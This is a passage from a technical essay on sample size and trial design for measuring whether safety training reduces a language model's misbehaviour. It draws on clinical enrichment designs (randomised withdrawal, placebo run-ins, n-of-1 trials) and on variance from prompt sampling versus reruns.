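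A weak screen can still be worth using if it is cheap. The screen that keeps half of the responsive units and 30% of the rest raises the total cost when r = 1 but halves it when r = 0.05. *Biochemical biomarkers of knee osteoarthritis progression* describes a similar case from prognostic enrichment, where a test only slightly better than chance can save money if screening costs $50 per person and the trial $1,000 per patient. In general, selection lowers the total cost only if r is less than (s² − q²)/q. In the worked case that limit is 3.6, so selection would still save money if screening a unit cost three times as much as confirming it.

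*Choosing inclusion criteria that minimize the time and cost of clinical trials* (Babbs, 2014) uses a cost model that accounts for delay to work out how strict a screen should be. In one example, 20% of patients are good responders, screening costs $1,000 per patient and treatment costs $10,000. Each patient gets a suitability score, which averages 5.5 among responders and 4 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The trial costs least with a cutoff between 5.6 and 6.1. Even a cutoff of 5.6 rejects 54% of the responders, but it also rejects about 95% of the others, who outnumber them four to one.

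Strict selection helps especially in that example because the poor responders do worse on the new treatment than on the control, so each one admitted lowers the average effect. Strict selection also depends on a steady supply of new patients. An evaluator with only 10 responsive prompts would be left with four or five, a small sample for any claim about the training.

False positives also make the confirmation stage understate the effect on responsive units. Tsai, Lee and Liu (2016), in *Addressing Loss of Efficiency Due to Misclassification Error in Enriched Clinical Trials*, constructed data for 480 patients who had tested positive for a drug's target, a quarter of them wrongly. The drug multiplied the death rate by 0.70 in patients who had the target and by 1.26 in those who didn't. The usual analysis estimated a ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so it failed to show a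 benefit. An analysis that modelled the two groups separately estimated 0.70 for patients who had the target, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.93. This second analysis needed an estimate of how many positive tests were correct, which investigators would have to get from earlier studies of the test.

The Biometric Research Program's *Biomarker Targeted Randomized Design*, an online calculator, compares trials with and without selection and takes the test's sensitivity and specificity as inputs. Simon's 2007 slides give ratios for a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, but three of them seem to be wrong. When 25% of patients have the target and the rest get no benefit, the slides list a ratio of 3, but the formula gives 3² = 9. The entries for 50% and 75% were also left unsquared. The entry for 10%, which is 25, is correct.

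### What the running example needs

On a responsive prompt, misbehaviour falls from 50% to 10%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate x is x(1 − x), and the two answers in a paired run are independent once the prompt is fixed, so their variances add: 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. With perfect selection, the evaluator therefore needs

n = 7.85 × 0.34 / 0.40² ≈ 17 paired runs

On an unresponsive prompt, misbehaviour stays at 50% and the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Over all 200 prompts the average variance is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.492, so the evaluator needs

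n = 7.85 × 0.492 / 0.02² ≈ 9,700 paired runs

That is about 48 paired runs on each prompt (or slightly more in total if the evaluator draws a new random prompt for each run). The ratio is about 580, well above the 400 given by 1/p². That formula is for equal variances, but answers on the responsive prompts vary less because misbehaviour is more predictable at 10% than at 50%. The variances differ by a factor of 0.492/0.34 = 1.45, and 400 × 1.45 is about 580. The trastuzumab ratio is also higher than the formula gives, at 17 instead of 16.

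The correction can also go the other way, and probably does on many safety tests. Suppose the model misbehaves on the 190 unresponsive prompts only 1% of the time, both before and after training, while its misbehaviour rate on the 10 responsive prompts still falls from 50% to 10%. The average effect is still 2 points, but the unresponsive prompts add very little noise. The evaluator would need about 700 paired runs on all the prompts, only 42 times as many as with perfect selection. So a concentrated effect is hardest to find when the model also misbehaves often, and unpredictably, on prompts that the training doesn't affect.

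The figure of 17 is a little low because the formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for so few yes-or-no answers. With an exact test on the pairs in which the two answers differ, 17 paired runs give only about 58% power, and the evaluator needs about 25 to reach 80%. An unselected study still needs nearly 400 times as many.

An imperfect screen loses much of this gain. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the average effect on the selected prompts is about 12 points. Confirming it takes about 250 paired runs, roughly 15 times as many as with perfect selection but 1/38 as many as with no selection. These counts exclude the screening runs, and because each prompt needs several of them, r may be well above 1. But an evaluator can rerun a selected prompt many times without screening it again, whereas investigators must screen every patient they add to a trial.

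Common sample-size tools can also lead users to test too few questions. Many of them calculate the sample for two separate groups, and a user who compares models on the same questions may then scale the result down to allow for pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that this gave about half the correct number with three of the five tools and formulas examined (515 questions instead of 1,028 in the worked example). This happens because the tools report the size of one group, and the scaling doesn't account for noise from both models.

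All these calculations also treat the units as independent. Prompts often come in families, such as paraphrases of one question or questions on one subject, and prompts in a family tend to respond similarly, so ten paraphrases provide less evidence about other prompts than ten unrelated questions. The same paper tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. When it treated the questions as independent, the benchmark was too small to separate 4 of 9 pairs of neighbouring models near the top of the ranking at 80% power. When it allowed for similarity within subjects, the number rose to 6, and two pairs that had seemed easy to separate needed more than three times as many questions as the benchmark contains. Selection could make this problem worse, since prompts that respond to the same training are likely to resemble each other.

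## How have clinical trials selected responders, and how well has it worked?

The power calculations treated the screen's quality as known. When no test predicts who will respond to a drug, investigators have often first given everyone the drug or a placebo, then selected patients by the result. A "responder" in these trials is a patient who improves during treatment for any reason. Only some responders belong to the responsive subset. The others would have improved anyway, and investigators can't tell the two groups apart from one course of treatment.

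In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 improve whether they take the drug or a placebo, 20 improve only on the drug, and 50 improve on neither. In a conventional randomised trial of this group, 50% of patients would improve on the drug and 30% on placebo, a gap of 20 percentage points. The designs below are meant to widen that gap by changing which patients enter the comparison.

### Treating everyone first, then randomising the responders

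In the most direct design, all patients first take the drug, and both they and their doctors know what it is. Investigators select the patients who improve, stop their treatment, and then randomise them to the drug or a placebo. The test of whether the drug works uses only the results from the randomised stage.

In the imagined population, 50 patients pass the open stage. All 50 would improve again on the drug, but only 30 (60%) would improve on placebo. The gap therefore doubles to 40 points, and the randomised stage needs about a quarter as many patients. Investigators must treat two patients openly for each one they randomise, so they need about half as many patients in total.

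These figures assume that a patient who improves once will do so every time. Suppose instead that each of the 100 patients has a 50% chance of improving in any course of the drug and a 30% chance in any course of placebo. A conventional trial would give the same result as before, 50% against 30%. But the patients who passed the open stage would differ from the rest only by luck, so the gap among them would still be 20 points, and the investigators would have treated twice as many patients as they needed to.

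The FDA considers this design particularly useful when few patients respond. It works only if the response appears soon after treatment starts and fades soon after treatment stops, and if stopping is safe. Cardiologists used it throughout the 1970s to develop drugs for irregular heartbeats.

*Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) describes a trial of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, that shows some of the difficulties. Over six weeks, 632 patients tried a placebo and two doses of tacrine, then took a placebo for two more weeks. The investigators then randomised the 215 patients (34%) whose scores on a dementia scale had improved by at least 4 points on the drug. After six more weeks, the tacrine group scored 2.4 points better than the placebo group on the cognitive part of the scale. The difference was highly significant, but two broader measures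 showed no significant benefit.

Even the 2.4-point difference may overstate tacrine's benefit. Patients who switched to placebo fell below their original level, which suggests a rebound from stopping the drug. Part of the difference could therefore be harm from withdrawal rather than benefit from treatment.

### Randomised withdrawal

Investigators can also leave out the pause and randomise responders while they are still taking the drug, so that some continue and the others unknowingly switch to a placebo. Amery and Dony (1975) proposed this design in *A clinical trial design avoiding undue placebo treatment* to spare patients long periods on placebo. The null hypothesis is that all the improvement in the open stage was a placebo effect. Amery and Dony rejected it in their own trial of an angina drug. Rejecting it establishes that the drug caused some of the improvement in some responders,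 which is a weaker claim than that it helps patients in general.

The best-known example is a trial of nifedipine for vasospastic angina, which is chest pain caused by spasms of the heart's arteries. The patients were already taking nifedipine and continued for two more weeks. Investigators then randomised 13 of them to stay on the drug for four weeks and 15 to take a placebo. Anyone whose severe angina returned left the trial early. Five patients on placebo did so and none on nifedipine, and the FDA approved the drug. The 28 patients were only just enough to show a difference. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, but with one fewer early withdrawal on placebo it would have been about 0.10.

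A trial of gamma-hydroxybutyrate for cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone, gave a clearer result with 55 patients who had all taken the drug for 7 to 44 months. Over two weeks, the median number of attacks rose by 21 among patients who switched to placebo and didn't change among those who continued. Recruitment was quick because long-term users were already available, but patients who had chosen to stay on the drug that long were a highly selected group.

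Kopec and colleagues (1993), in *Randomized Discontinuation Trials*, used a computer model to compare this design with a conventional trial. Across the assumptions they tested, the randomised stage needed only 20–50% as many patients, but that excludes the open stage. If a third of patients pass the open stage, as in the tacrine trial, investigators would have to treat 0.6 to 1.5 times as many patients in it as a conventional trial would randomise, so the design could need more patients overall.

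The result also depends on how the effect is spread across patients. In 2005, Freidlin and Simon compared the designs and found that randomised withdrawal did worse than immediate randomisation when the drug helped all patients equally, but could do better when only a subset was sensitive to it. The two imagined populations also differ in how the effect is spread, and an investigator with only the overall improvement rates can't know which one resembles the real patients.

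A trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib used withdrawal differently, to study the patients whose response was unclear. The drug can stop a tumour from growing without shrinking it, so a stable tumour might reflect either the drug or a slow-growing cancer. *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology* (Mukherjee, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) reports that 202 patients enrolled. After 12 weeks on sorafenib, 79 had tumours that had shrunk by at least a quarter, and they stayed on the drug. Another 43 had tumours that had grown by at least a quarter, and they stopped taking it.

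The investigators randomised only the 65 patients whose tumours had stayed stable. Twelve weeks later, the cancer had not progressed in 50% of those still on sorafenib and 18% of those on placebo. A larger conventional trial later confirmed the drug's benefit. The withdrawal trial randomised the patients for whom a control group was most needed, but the 32-point gap applies only to them and gives no estimate for the 79 whose tumours shrank.

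**What the comparison estimates.** Mukherjee and colleagues analyse such trials by their estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population, the treatments and the outcome. Investigators can describe the population of a conventional trial before they start, but the population of a withdrawal trial is whoever met the criterion in the open stage. A doctor cannot identify those people before treating them. The treatment also differs, because a withdrawal trial tests whether to continue a drug rather than whether to start it.

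Trials that withdraw a drug can give very different results from trials that start it. When investigators withdrew digoxin from patients with heart failure, the risk of worsening rose almost sixfold (confidence interval 2.1 to 17.2). In another trial, starting digoxin reduced hospital admissions for heart failure by 28% but did not improve survival. The patients and outcomes differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who knew only the withdrawal result would probably expect too much of the drug.

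Another risk is circularity, which arises when investigators select patients on one measure and then test them on nearly the same one. The sorafenib trial came close to this, since it used tumour growth for both. The JAVELIN Gastric 100 trial avoided it by selecting patients whose stomach cancer had not progressed on chemotherapy and then measuring survival. It randomised 499 of the 805 enrolled patients to a new drug, avelumab, or to more chemotherapy, and found no significant difference in survival. But selecting patients who had already done well on chemotherapy did not make them more likely to respond to avelumab, and it may have made chemotherapy harder to beat.

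Lehert collected 36 withdrawal trials, 22 of them on pain, and put their outcomes on a common scale on which lower scores are better. The average score fell from 7.9 to 3.1 during the open stage. By the end of the randomised stage, it had risen to 6.1 in the control groups and 4.1 in the groups that stayed on the drug. The apparent gain during open treatment was 4.7 points, but the difference between the randomised groups was only 2. The comparison is rough, because carry-over from the open stage may have helped the control groups, but it suggests that much of the apparent response to the drug had other causes.

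Lehert found no significant bias in the estimated treatment effect from either the open stage or the selection that followed, but with only 36 trials, a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. Both features helped predict final scores in the control groups. Lehert calculated that adjusting for them would reduce the sample needed for 90% power from 66 patients per group to 34.

That saving is doubtful for any single trial. The calculation uses differences between the averages of 36 trials, which may have little to do with differences between patients within a trial. One of the two adjustments is also for the share of patients selected. That share is the same for everyone in a trial, so, as Lehert acknowledges, a single study can't adjust for it. Investigators can still adjust for how much each patient changed during the open stage, using data they already have.

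Patients who cannot tolerate a drug drop out during the open stage, so the randomised stage makes the drug look safer than it is. In one trial of the heart drug carvedilol, 14.5% of the patients randomised to it withdrew because of adverse effects. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the events from the open stage, the figure rose to 24.4%, compared with 6.3% on placebo. Some of those early events may have come from the disease rather than the drug, but the open stage had no control group to show how many.

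Patients who have taken a drug for weeks may also notice when they stop receiving it, and their expectations can affect the symptoms they report. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of almost 2,000 trials of many kinds in which effects averaged 13% larger when blinding was absent or inadequate.

### Run-in periods

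A placebo run-in removes people who would improve without the drug. Everyone takes a placebo for a week or more, then investigators drop those who get better and randomise the rest. The test uses only data collected after randomisation. In the first imagined population, 70 patients would remain. Of these, 20 (29%) would improve on the drug and none would improve on placebo, so the gap would widen from 20 percentage points to 29.

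Run-ins in real trials have achieved less. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues examine a trial that added either pindolol or a placebo to the antidepressant fluoxetine. A seven-day run-in on placebo removed 19 of 132 patients because their depression had already lifted. Among those randomised, 75% improved with pindolol and 59% without it. If the 19 had also been randomised, and all had improved regardless of group, the rates would have been 78% and 65%.

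The paper gives p-values of 0.04 for the actual trial and 0.09 for the version without exclusions, and concludes that the run-in increased statistical power. The counts don't support this, because the 0.04 matches a one-sided test and the 0.09 a two-sided test. Two-sided tests give about 0.08 and 0.09, so removing the placebo responders made almost no difference. A week was probably too short to find most of the patients who would improve without pindolol, especially as the control group went on to take fluoxetine.

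Investigators can also use a run-in to select people by their behaviour. Janes, Zhu and Brown (2020), in *Designing HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trials*, simulated trials that offer everyone PrEP, a daily pill that prevents HIV infection. Trials must offer it for ethical reasons, but it leaves fewer infections for a vaccine to prevent. In their run-in design, people who want PrEP take it for six months and then have a blood test to check how much they have taken. Investigators randomise those who have taken very little, and everyone who declined PrEP at the start, to the vaccine or a placebo.

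The simulated vaccine halved the risk of infection, and the trial had to show that it reduced the risk by more than a quarter. The table gives the power with 5,000 people randomised, in a scenario where people at high risk tended to take fewer pills.

| Who is randomised | Power |
|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 66% |
| Only people who decline PrEP at the start | 75% |
| Those who decline, plus poor adherents after one run-in | 80% |
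| Those who decline, plus poor adherents after up to three run-ins | 77% |

More screening didn't help here, because the later run-ins added people who had been taking enough PrEP to have some protection. When run-ins lasted three months instead of six, the three-stage design did best in most scenarios.

When risk and adherence were unrelated, the design with one run-in needed to randomise 6,762 participants for 90% power, compared with 9,000 for a trial of everyone eligible. But 43% of the people it enrolled never reached randomisation, so it would have to enrol nearly 11,900. These results are also not evidence that trials can find responders, because the simulated vaccine worked equally well for everyone. The run-in increased power by selecting people more likely to become infected, which is prognostic enrichment.

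### Trials in people whom another drug has failed

Two drugs can be hard to tell apart when most patients do well on both. In an example from the FDA, 90% of patients respond to a new drug and 80% to an existing one. A trial with 90% power to detect this difference needs about 600 patients. If investigators select only patients who have not responded to the existing drug, and the new drug works for half of them, the trial needs fewer than 40. It randomises these patients to the new drug or the existing one and compares their responses afterwards.

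To find 40 such patients, investigators must first treat about 200 with the existing drug, so the reduction in patients is closer to threefold than fifteenfold. The example also assumes that few patients respond to the existing drug on a second attempt, but in the captopril trial about a quarter did. At that rate the trial would compare response rates of 50% and 25%, which takes about 150 patients, and investigators would have to treat more than 700 to find them, more than the ordinary trial needs.

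The trial of clozapine, an antipsychotic, is an example of when this design is worth the effort. Clozapine causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1% of patients, so its developer had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs. The trial enrolled patients with schizophrenia who had a history of poor response to treatment and had not improved after six weeks on haloperidol. On a standard measure of overall improvement, 71% responded to clozapine and 37% to chlorpromazine, another older drug. The FDA approved clozapine for patients whom other drugs had failed. A result from patients selected this way doesn't show that a drug is better for patients in general.

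A similar trial of painkillers found no difference between the drugs. Patients with osteoarthritis who had not responded to celecoxib took either rofecoxib or celecoxib again, and pain fell quickly and considerably in both groups. As in the captopril trial, only the comparison with patients who went back to the old drug guarded against a false conclusion, in this case that switching to rofecoxib had reduced the pain.

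The design can also be used to study side effects, and one such trial screened patients unusually carefully. ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, make some people cough. The investigators took patients with a history of this, gave them the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, and kept only those who coughed again, so each patient had shown the effect at least twice. They then stopped the drug and required the cough to disappear before randomising 84 patients to lisinopril, losartan or a diuretic. The cough returned in 97% of those on lisinopril, compared with 18% on losartan and 21% on the diuretic.

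### Two randomised stages

The designs described so far use the first stage only to choose patients. The sequential parallel comparison design, which Fava and colleagues proposed for psychiatric drugs, also uses it to test the drug. According to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials*, investigators first randomise everyone to the drug or a placebo. They then take the people who did not improve on placebo and randomise them again to the drug or a placebo. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* explains that the analysis combines the data from both comparisons.

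The usual statistic is a weighted average:

combined effect = w × (gap in stage 1) + (1 − w) × (gap in stage 2)

Investigators fix the weight w in advance. In the first imagined population the gaps are 20 and 29 points, so equal weights give a combined effect of about 24. The gain is smaller than from a placebo run-in, but the analysis uses everyone's first-stage data.

A significant result is harder to interpret than one from a conventional trial because the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect in either stage. Rejecting it doesn't prove that the drug works in the whole population. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* also reports that the design has disappointed in practice, with placebo response rates still between 30% and 40%.

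*A two-way enriched clinical trial design* adds a withdrawal comparison. After the same first stage, investigators randomise again both the people who did not improve on placebo and the people who improved on the drug. In the imagined population, the gap is 29 points among the placebo non-responders and 40 among the drug responders. The test uses all the first-stage data and the second-stage data from both groups. Because some drug responders now stop treatment, rebound and carry-over become possible again. *Comparison of novel methods in two‐way enriched clinical trial design* (2019) notes that the original tests also handled only yes-or-no outcomes.

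*Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* describes a related design with three stages, each tested separately. The first compares the drug with placebo, and the other two are withdrawal stages, one for those who respond initially and one for placebo non-responders who later respond to the drug. Fisher's method combines the three p-values into one, so three p-values of 0.10 give a combined value of about 0.03. The design needs fewer patients than a conventional trial, but it suits only chronic conditions in which treatment effects wear off completely, and it provides weaker evidence on safety.

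### Counterparts for language models

Withdrawal is easy to copy if developers put the safety training in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they can attach to a model or remove. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so there is no rebound or carry-over, and stopping the intervention gives the same comparison as starting it. Trying to undo the training with more training may leave traces of the first round.

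It is harder to find an equivalent of a placebo for a model. A model has no expectations and doesn't recover by itself, but fine-tuning on almost any data can change its answers. An evaluator could therefore use a copy of the model fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless data as the placebo group. Kaplan's control model, trained on correct medical advice, served a similar purpose. Blinding still matters for whoever scores the answers, whether a person or another model.

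The largest difference from clinical trials is in the first stage, where an evaluator has results for every prompt both with and without the training. The screen can therefore keep only the prompts on which the model misbehaves without the training and behaves well with it. In the imagined population, this would select exactly the 20 patients who improve only on the drug.

| Trial design | Operation on a language model | Where the match fails |
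|---|---|---|
| Open treatment, then randomisation of responders | Run all prompts on the fine-tuned model, keep those with safe answers, then run both models on them | No pause is needed for the effect to wear off. The screen also keeps prompts that were safe before the training |
| Randomised withdrawal | Remove the adapter, or return to the saved checkpoint, and rerun the prompts that had safe answers | Removal is exact, so it can't reveal dependence or rebound |
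| Placebo run-in | Drop prompts on which the original model, or a copy trained on unrelated data, already behaves well | There is no placebo effect in the medical sense. The original model alone can't show what fine-tuning on any data would do |
| Trial in non-responders | Keep prompts on which an existing safety method fails, then rerun that method alongside the new one | A close match, but adding the new training to the old creates a third condition that needs its own comparison |
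| Sequential parallel comparison | Run both models on all prompts, rerun both on those where the original misbehaved, and combine the results | Every prompt already has both conditions in stage 1, so the second stage isn't needed to give untreated units a turn |
| Two-way enriched design | As above, but also rerun prompts on which the fine-tuned model behaved well | The two selected groups overlap, so the analysis must not count the same runs twice |

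## What do cheap reruns change?

After a patient has taken a drug for six weeks, the disease may have progressed, traces of the drug may remain, and the patient remembers being treated. A language model keeps no trace of earlier runs, so an evaluator can give it the same prompt a thousand times, with and without the safety training. These reruns reduce the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from testing some prompts and not others.

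### The n-of-1 trial

An n-of-1 trial is the closest doctors come to rerunning a patient. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, describes the usual design. The patient goes through several cycles, each with one period on treatment A and one on treatment B in random order. The difference in outcome between the two periods of a cycle estimates how the treatments compare in that patient, much as a paired run does for one prompt. Because the two periods are close together, slow changes in the disease affect both about equally.

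The effect of one treatment can carry over into the next period. Senn advises leaving a washout gap between treatments and, if necessary, measuring only towards the end of each period. Other designs try to correct for carry-over statistically, but Senn thinks these designs rely on implausible assumptions.

All this takes time, so patients complete few cycles. The median is three, according to *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*. With treatment periods of four to six weeks, which *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies with off-label precision treatments in monogenic epilepsies* discusses, three cycles last 24 to 36 weeks, not counting washouts. Each cycle gives one difference between treatments, and three differences are too few to show how much they vary. A 95% interval based on one patient's three cycles therefore extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the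 estimate. When Senn pools the variability of 12 simulated asthma patients, the interval extends only 2.1 standard errors on either side.

An evaluator can collect 50 paired runs on a prompt in minutes, with no washout period. But reruns are less informative if they aren't independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider could make them dependent by caching answers or changing its servers during the study. Alternating between the two models, as n-of-1 trials alternate between treatments, protects against gradual drift. It doesn't protect against caching, though long answers that repeat word for word would be a warning sign.

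### How much noise reruns remove

Suppose an evaluator runs n prompts R times in each condition, takes the difference in misbehaviour on each prompt, and averages the differences. The variance of that average is

(σ_b² + σ_w² / R) / n

Here σ_b², the between-prompt variance, measures how much the true effect differs between prompts. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the variance of the difference in a single paired run on a given prompt, averaged over prompts. The observed difference on a prompt is its true effect plus noise from the answers. Averaging R paired runs divides the noise variance by R but does not change the true effect. Averaging over n prompts then divides both σ_b² and σ_w²/R by n.

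*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates both parts for many pairs of models. One example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. The table shows how far apart two scores must be to differ significantly at the 5% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6% | 11% |
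| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing removes the noise from difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes the noise from randomness in their answers. Using both achieves much more than using either alone, which leaves the other source of noise in place. However, these differences are thresholds for significance, and a study detects a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

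Wang also compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. With one answer per task, the paired comparison gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 (a p-value of about 0.0005). If the difference stays the same, five times as many answers can raise a z-score of 1.7 to at most 3.8, so the gain was close to the maximum. However, each run's five checkpoints were slightly different models rather than reruns of one model, so the averaging also smoothed out changes between checkpoints.

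Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over reruns. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise at temperature 0.8 came from variation in the model's answers, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, and the total was about the same. A low temperature makes a model repeat its answer to each question, but which questions it gets right is still partly luck, and averaging over reruns can no longer remove that luck.

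Reruns help much less when the aim is to score one model. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with each of two prompt templates. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from differences in difficulty between problems, whereas a paired comparison cancels most of those differences. The study also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which leaves less noise for reruns to remove.

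Both studies measured correct answers, not safety. Reruns should help most on prompts where the model misbehaves about half the time, and least where it nearly always behaves the same way.

### The running example with new prompts

The earlier calculations for the running example concerned 200 particular prompts. Now suppose instead that the evaluator draws prompts from a large population in which 5% respond, each with a 40-point effect. The between-prompt variance is

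σ_b² = p(1 − p)d² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.40² = 0.0076

The within-prompt variance is 0.492, as before. For 80% power to detect the 2-point average effect, the evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × (0.0076 + 0.492/R) / 0.02² ≈ 149 + 9,656/R prompts

Each prompt needs R runs of each model, so the total is 2nR, or about 19,300 + 298R runs.

| Paired runs per prompt | Prompts needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,805 | 19,600 |
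| 8 | 1,356 | 21,700 |
| 50 | 342 | 34,200 |
| 200 | 197 | 79,000 |
| Unlimited | 149 | Unlimited |

Reruns reduce the number of prompts needed by a factor of up to 66, but they never reduce the number of runs needed. The noise from the answers depends only on the total number of runs, regardless of how the evaluator divides them among prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated calls to a model acting as a judge. Unlike a rerun, a run on a new prompt also reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling prompts.

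With unlimited reruns, the noise from the answers disappears and the requirement becomes

n = 7.85 × (1 − p)/p

The number of prompts needed no longer depends on the size of the effect. It grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the responsive share, so halving that share roughly doubles the number of prompts. With one run per prompt, the number grows roughly as 1/p² and would quadruple. The evaluator now needs only enough prompts to include some responsive ones, and 149 prompts contain seven or eight on average.

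The normal approximation behind the formula is weak with so few responsive prompts. About 96% of the time, a sample of 149 contains between 3 and 13 of them. If the evaluator knew every effect exactly, a standard test would be significant whenever the sample contained at least four, which happens 94% of the time rather than the planned 80%. But when the confidence interval misses the true average, it is more likely to understate the effect than overstate it. The interval should fall entirely below the true average 2.5% of the time and entirely above it equally often, but it falls below about 6% of the time and above less than 1%.

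### How many reruns per prompt?

The best number of reruns depends on what a prompt costs. Let C be the cost of obtaining one prompt and c the cost of one paired run. The total cost is n(C + Rc), and since n is proportional to σ_b² + σ_w²/R, the evaluator should minimise

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (C + Rc)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on R. One, σ_b²Rc, grows with R, and the other, σ_w²C/R, shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

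R* = √(σ_w²C / σ_b²c)

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for the score of a single model. If prompts are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means running each model once per prompt. If a prompt costs as much as a paired run, the best number of paired runs per prompt in the running example is √(0.492/0.0076), or about eight. Using 4 or 16 instead raises the total cost by only 5%.

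Prompts often cost far more than runs. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study of tool calls, each result cost about 0.7 cents. If writing and checking each prompt took $10 of an expert's time, the best number of reruns per prompt in the running example would be about 220. The example would then need about 190 prompts and cost roughly $2,500. With one paired run per prompt, it would cost about $98,000, nearly all of it for writing and checking prompts.

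Fewer reruns are enough when the model rarely misbehaves on the unresponsive prompts. If it misbehaves on them 1% of the time before and after training, instead of 50%, the within-prompt variance falls from 0.492 to about 0.036. The best number of reruns then falls from eight to two, assuming a prompt uses as much of the budget as a paired run.

Evaluators can also vary the number of reruns from prompt to prompt. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that stops sampling once its estimates are precise enough. Pilditch reports that, in an evaluation of 200 items planned for 10 runs each, this removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses disagreement between repeats to set the width of the confidence interval.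 On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the intervals were 30.6% narrower at the median than with uniform random sampling.

Reducing the number of runs this way depends on some prompts being noisier than others. For a comparison on a fixed set of prompts, the most efficient plan gives each prompt runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its paired difference. In the running example, this reduces the total by almost nothing because all the prompts are about equally noisy. If the unresponsive prompts misbehave only 1% of the time, the total falls from about 700 paired runs to 520, with about two on each unresponsive prompt and nine on each responsive one. The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so the reduction would be somewhat smaller in a real study.

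### Conclusions about these prompts or about new ones

An evaluator may want to know the average effect on the tested prompts or on new ones. For the tested prompts, the between-prompt variance adds no uncertainty because the set is fixed. The variance of the average is then σ_w²/(nR), which enough reruns can make as small as the evaluator likes. For new prompts, the variance also includes σ_b²/n, which reruns don't reduce.

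In the running example, with 50 paired runs on each of 200 prompts, the 95% interval around the 2-point average is plus or minus 1.4 points for these prompts and 1.8 points for new ones. With 1,000 paired runs on each prompt, the margins fall to 0.3 and 1.2 points. The extra reruns make the estimate much more precise for the 200 prompts tested, but improve it far less for other prompts.

Zhou and colleagues show that treating all 495 runs of a model (five on each of 99 problems) as independent gives the wrong interval both for new problems and for the fixed set. For new problems, the interval is about half as wide as it should be, because five attempts at one problem provide much less information than one attempt at each of five problems. For the fixed set, it is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise. With intervals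 suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models were too close to separate.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* regards the fixed set as the right target only when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions. A developer's list of known failures is similar, since the developer wants to know whether training fixed those failures. A claim that a model is safer for its users, however, concerns new prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* also treats prompts as a sample from a wider population, and argues that otherwise the gap between two models is a fixed quantity that needs no test. The underlying gap is indeed fixed in that case, but an evaluator who samples answers still has to estimate it from noisy data.

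The distinction disappears when the question is only whether the training had any effect at all. Senn notes that if a treatment does nothing for any patient, the effect can't vary between patients, so every cycle counts as an independent observation. By the same logic, an evaluator testing whether training changed behaviour on any prompt can treat every paired run as independent. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect shows that training changed behaviour on at least one of the tested prompts, but it doesn't establish the average effect on new ones.

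Calculating an interval for new prompts also requires assuming that the tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts of interest, which is rarely true. Senn makes the same point about patients, who are almost never a random sample of any identifiable population. He suggests doing the analysis as if they were, while recognising that it will understate the uncertainty.

### Measuring how uneven the effect is

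Reruns also let an evaluator estimate σ_b², which helps distinguish the three patterns of effect. The earlier examples all have an average effect of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the effect across prompts is zero when the effect is diffuse, about 9 points when it is concentrated and 12 points when it is mixed.

The variance of the observed differences overstates the true between-prompt variance. In the running example with five paired runs per prompt, it would be about 0.106, or 14 times the true value. The evaluator therefore needs to subtract an estimate of σ_w²/R. Wang tested this kind of correction on pairs of models with five answers per maths problem. Without the correction, the estimated variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 problems, because adding problems does not reduce the bias.

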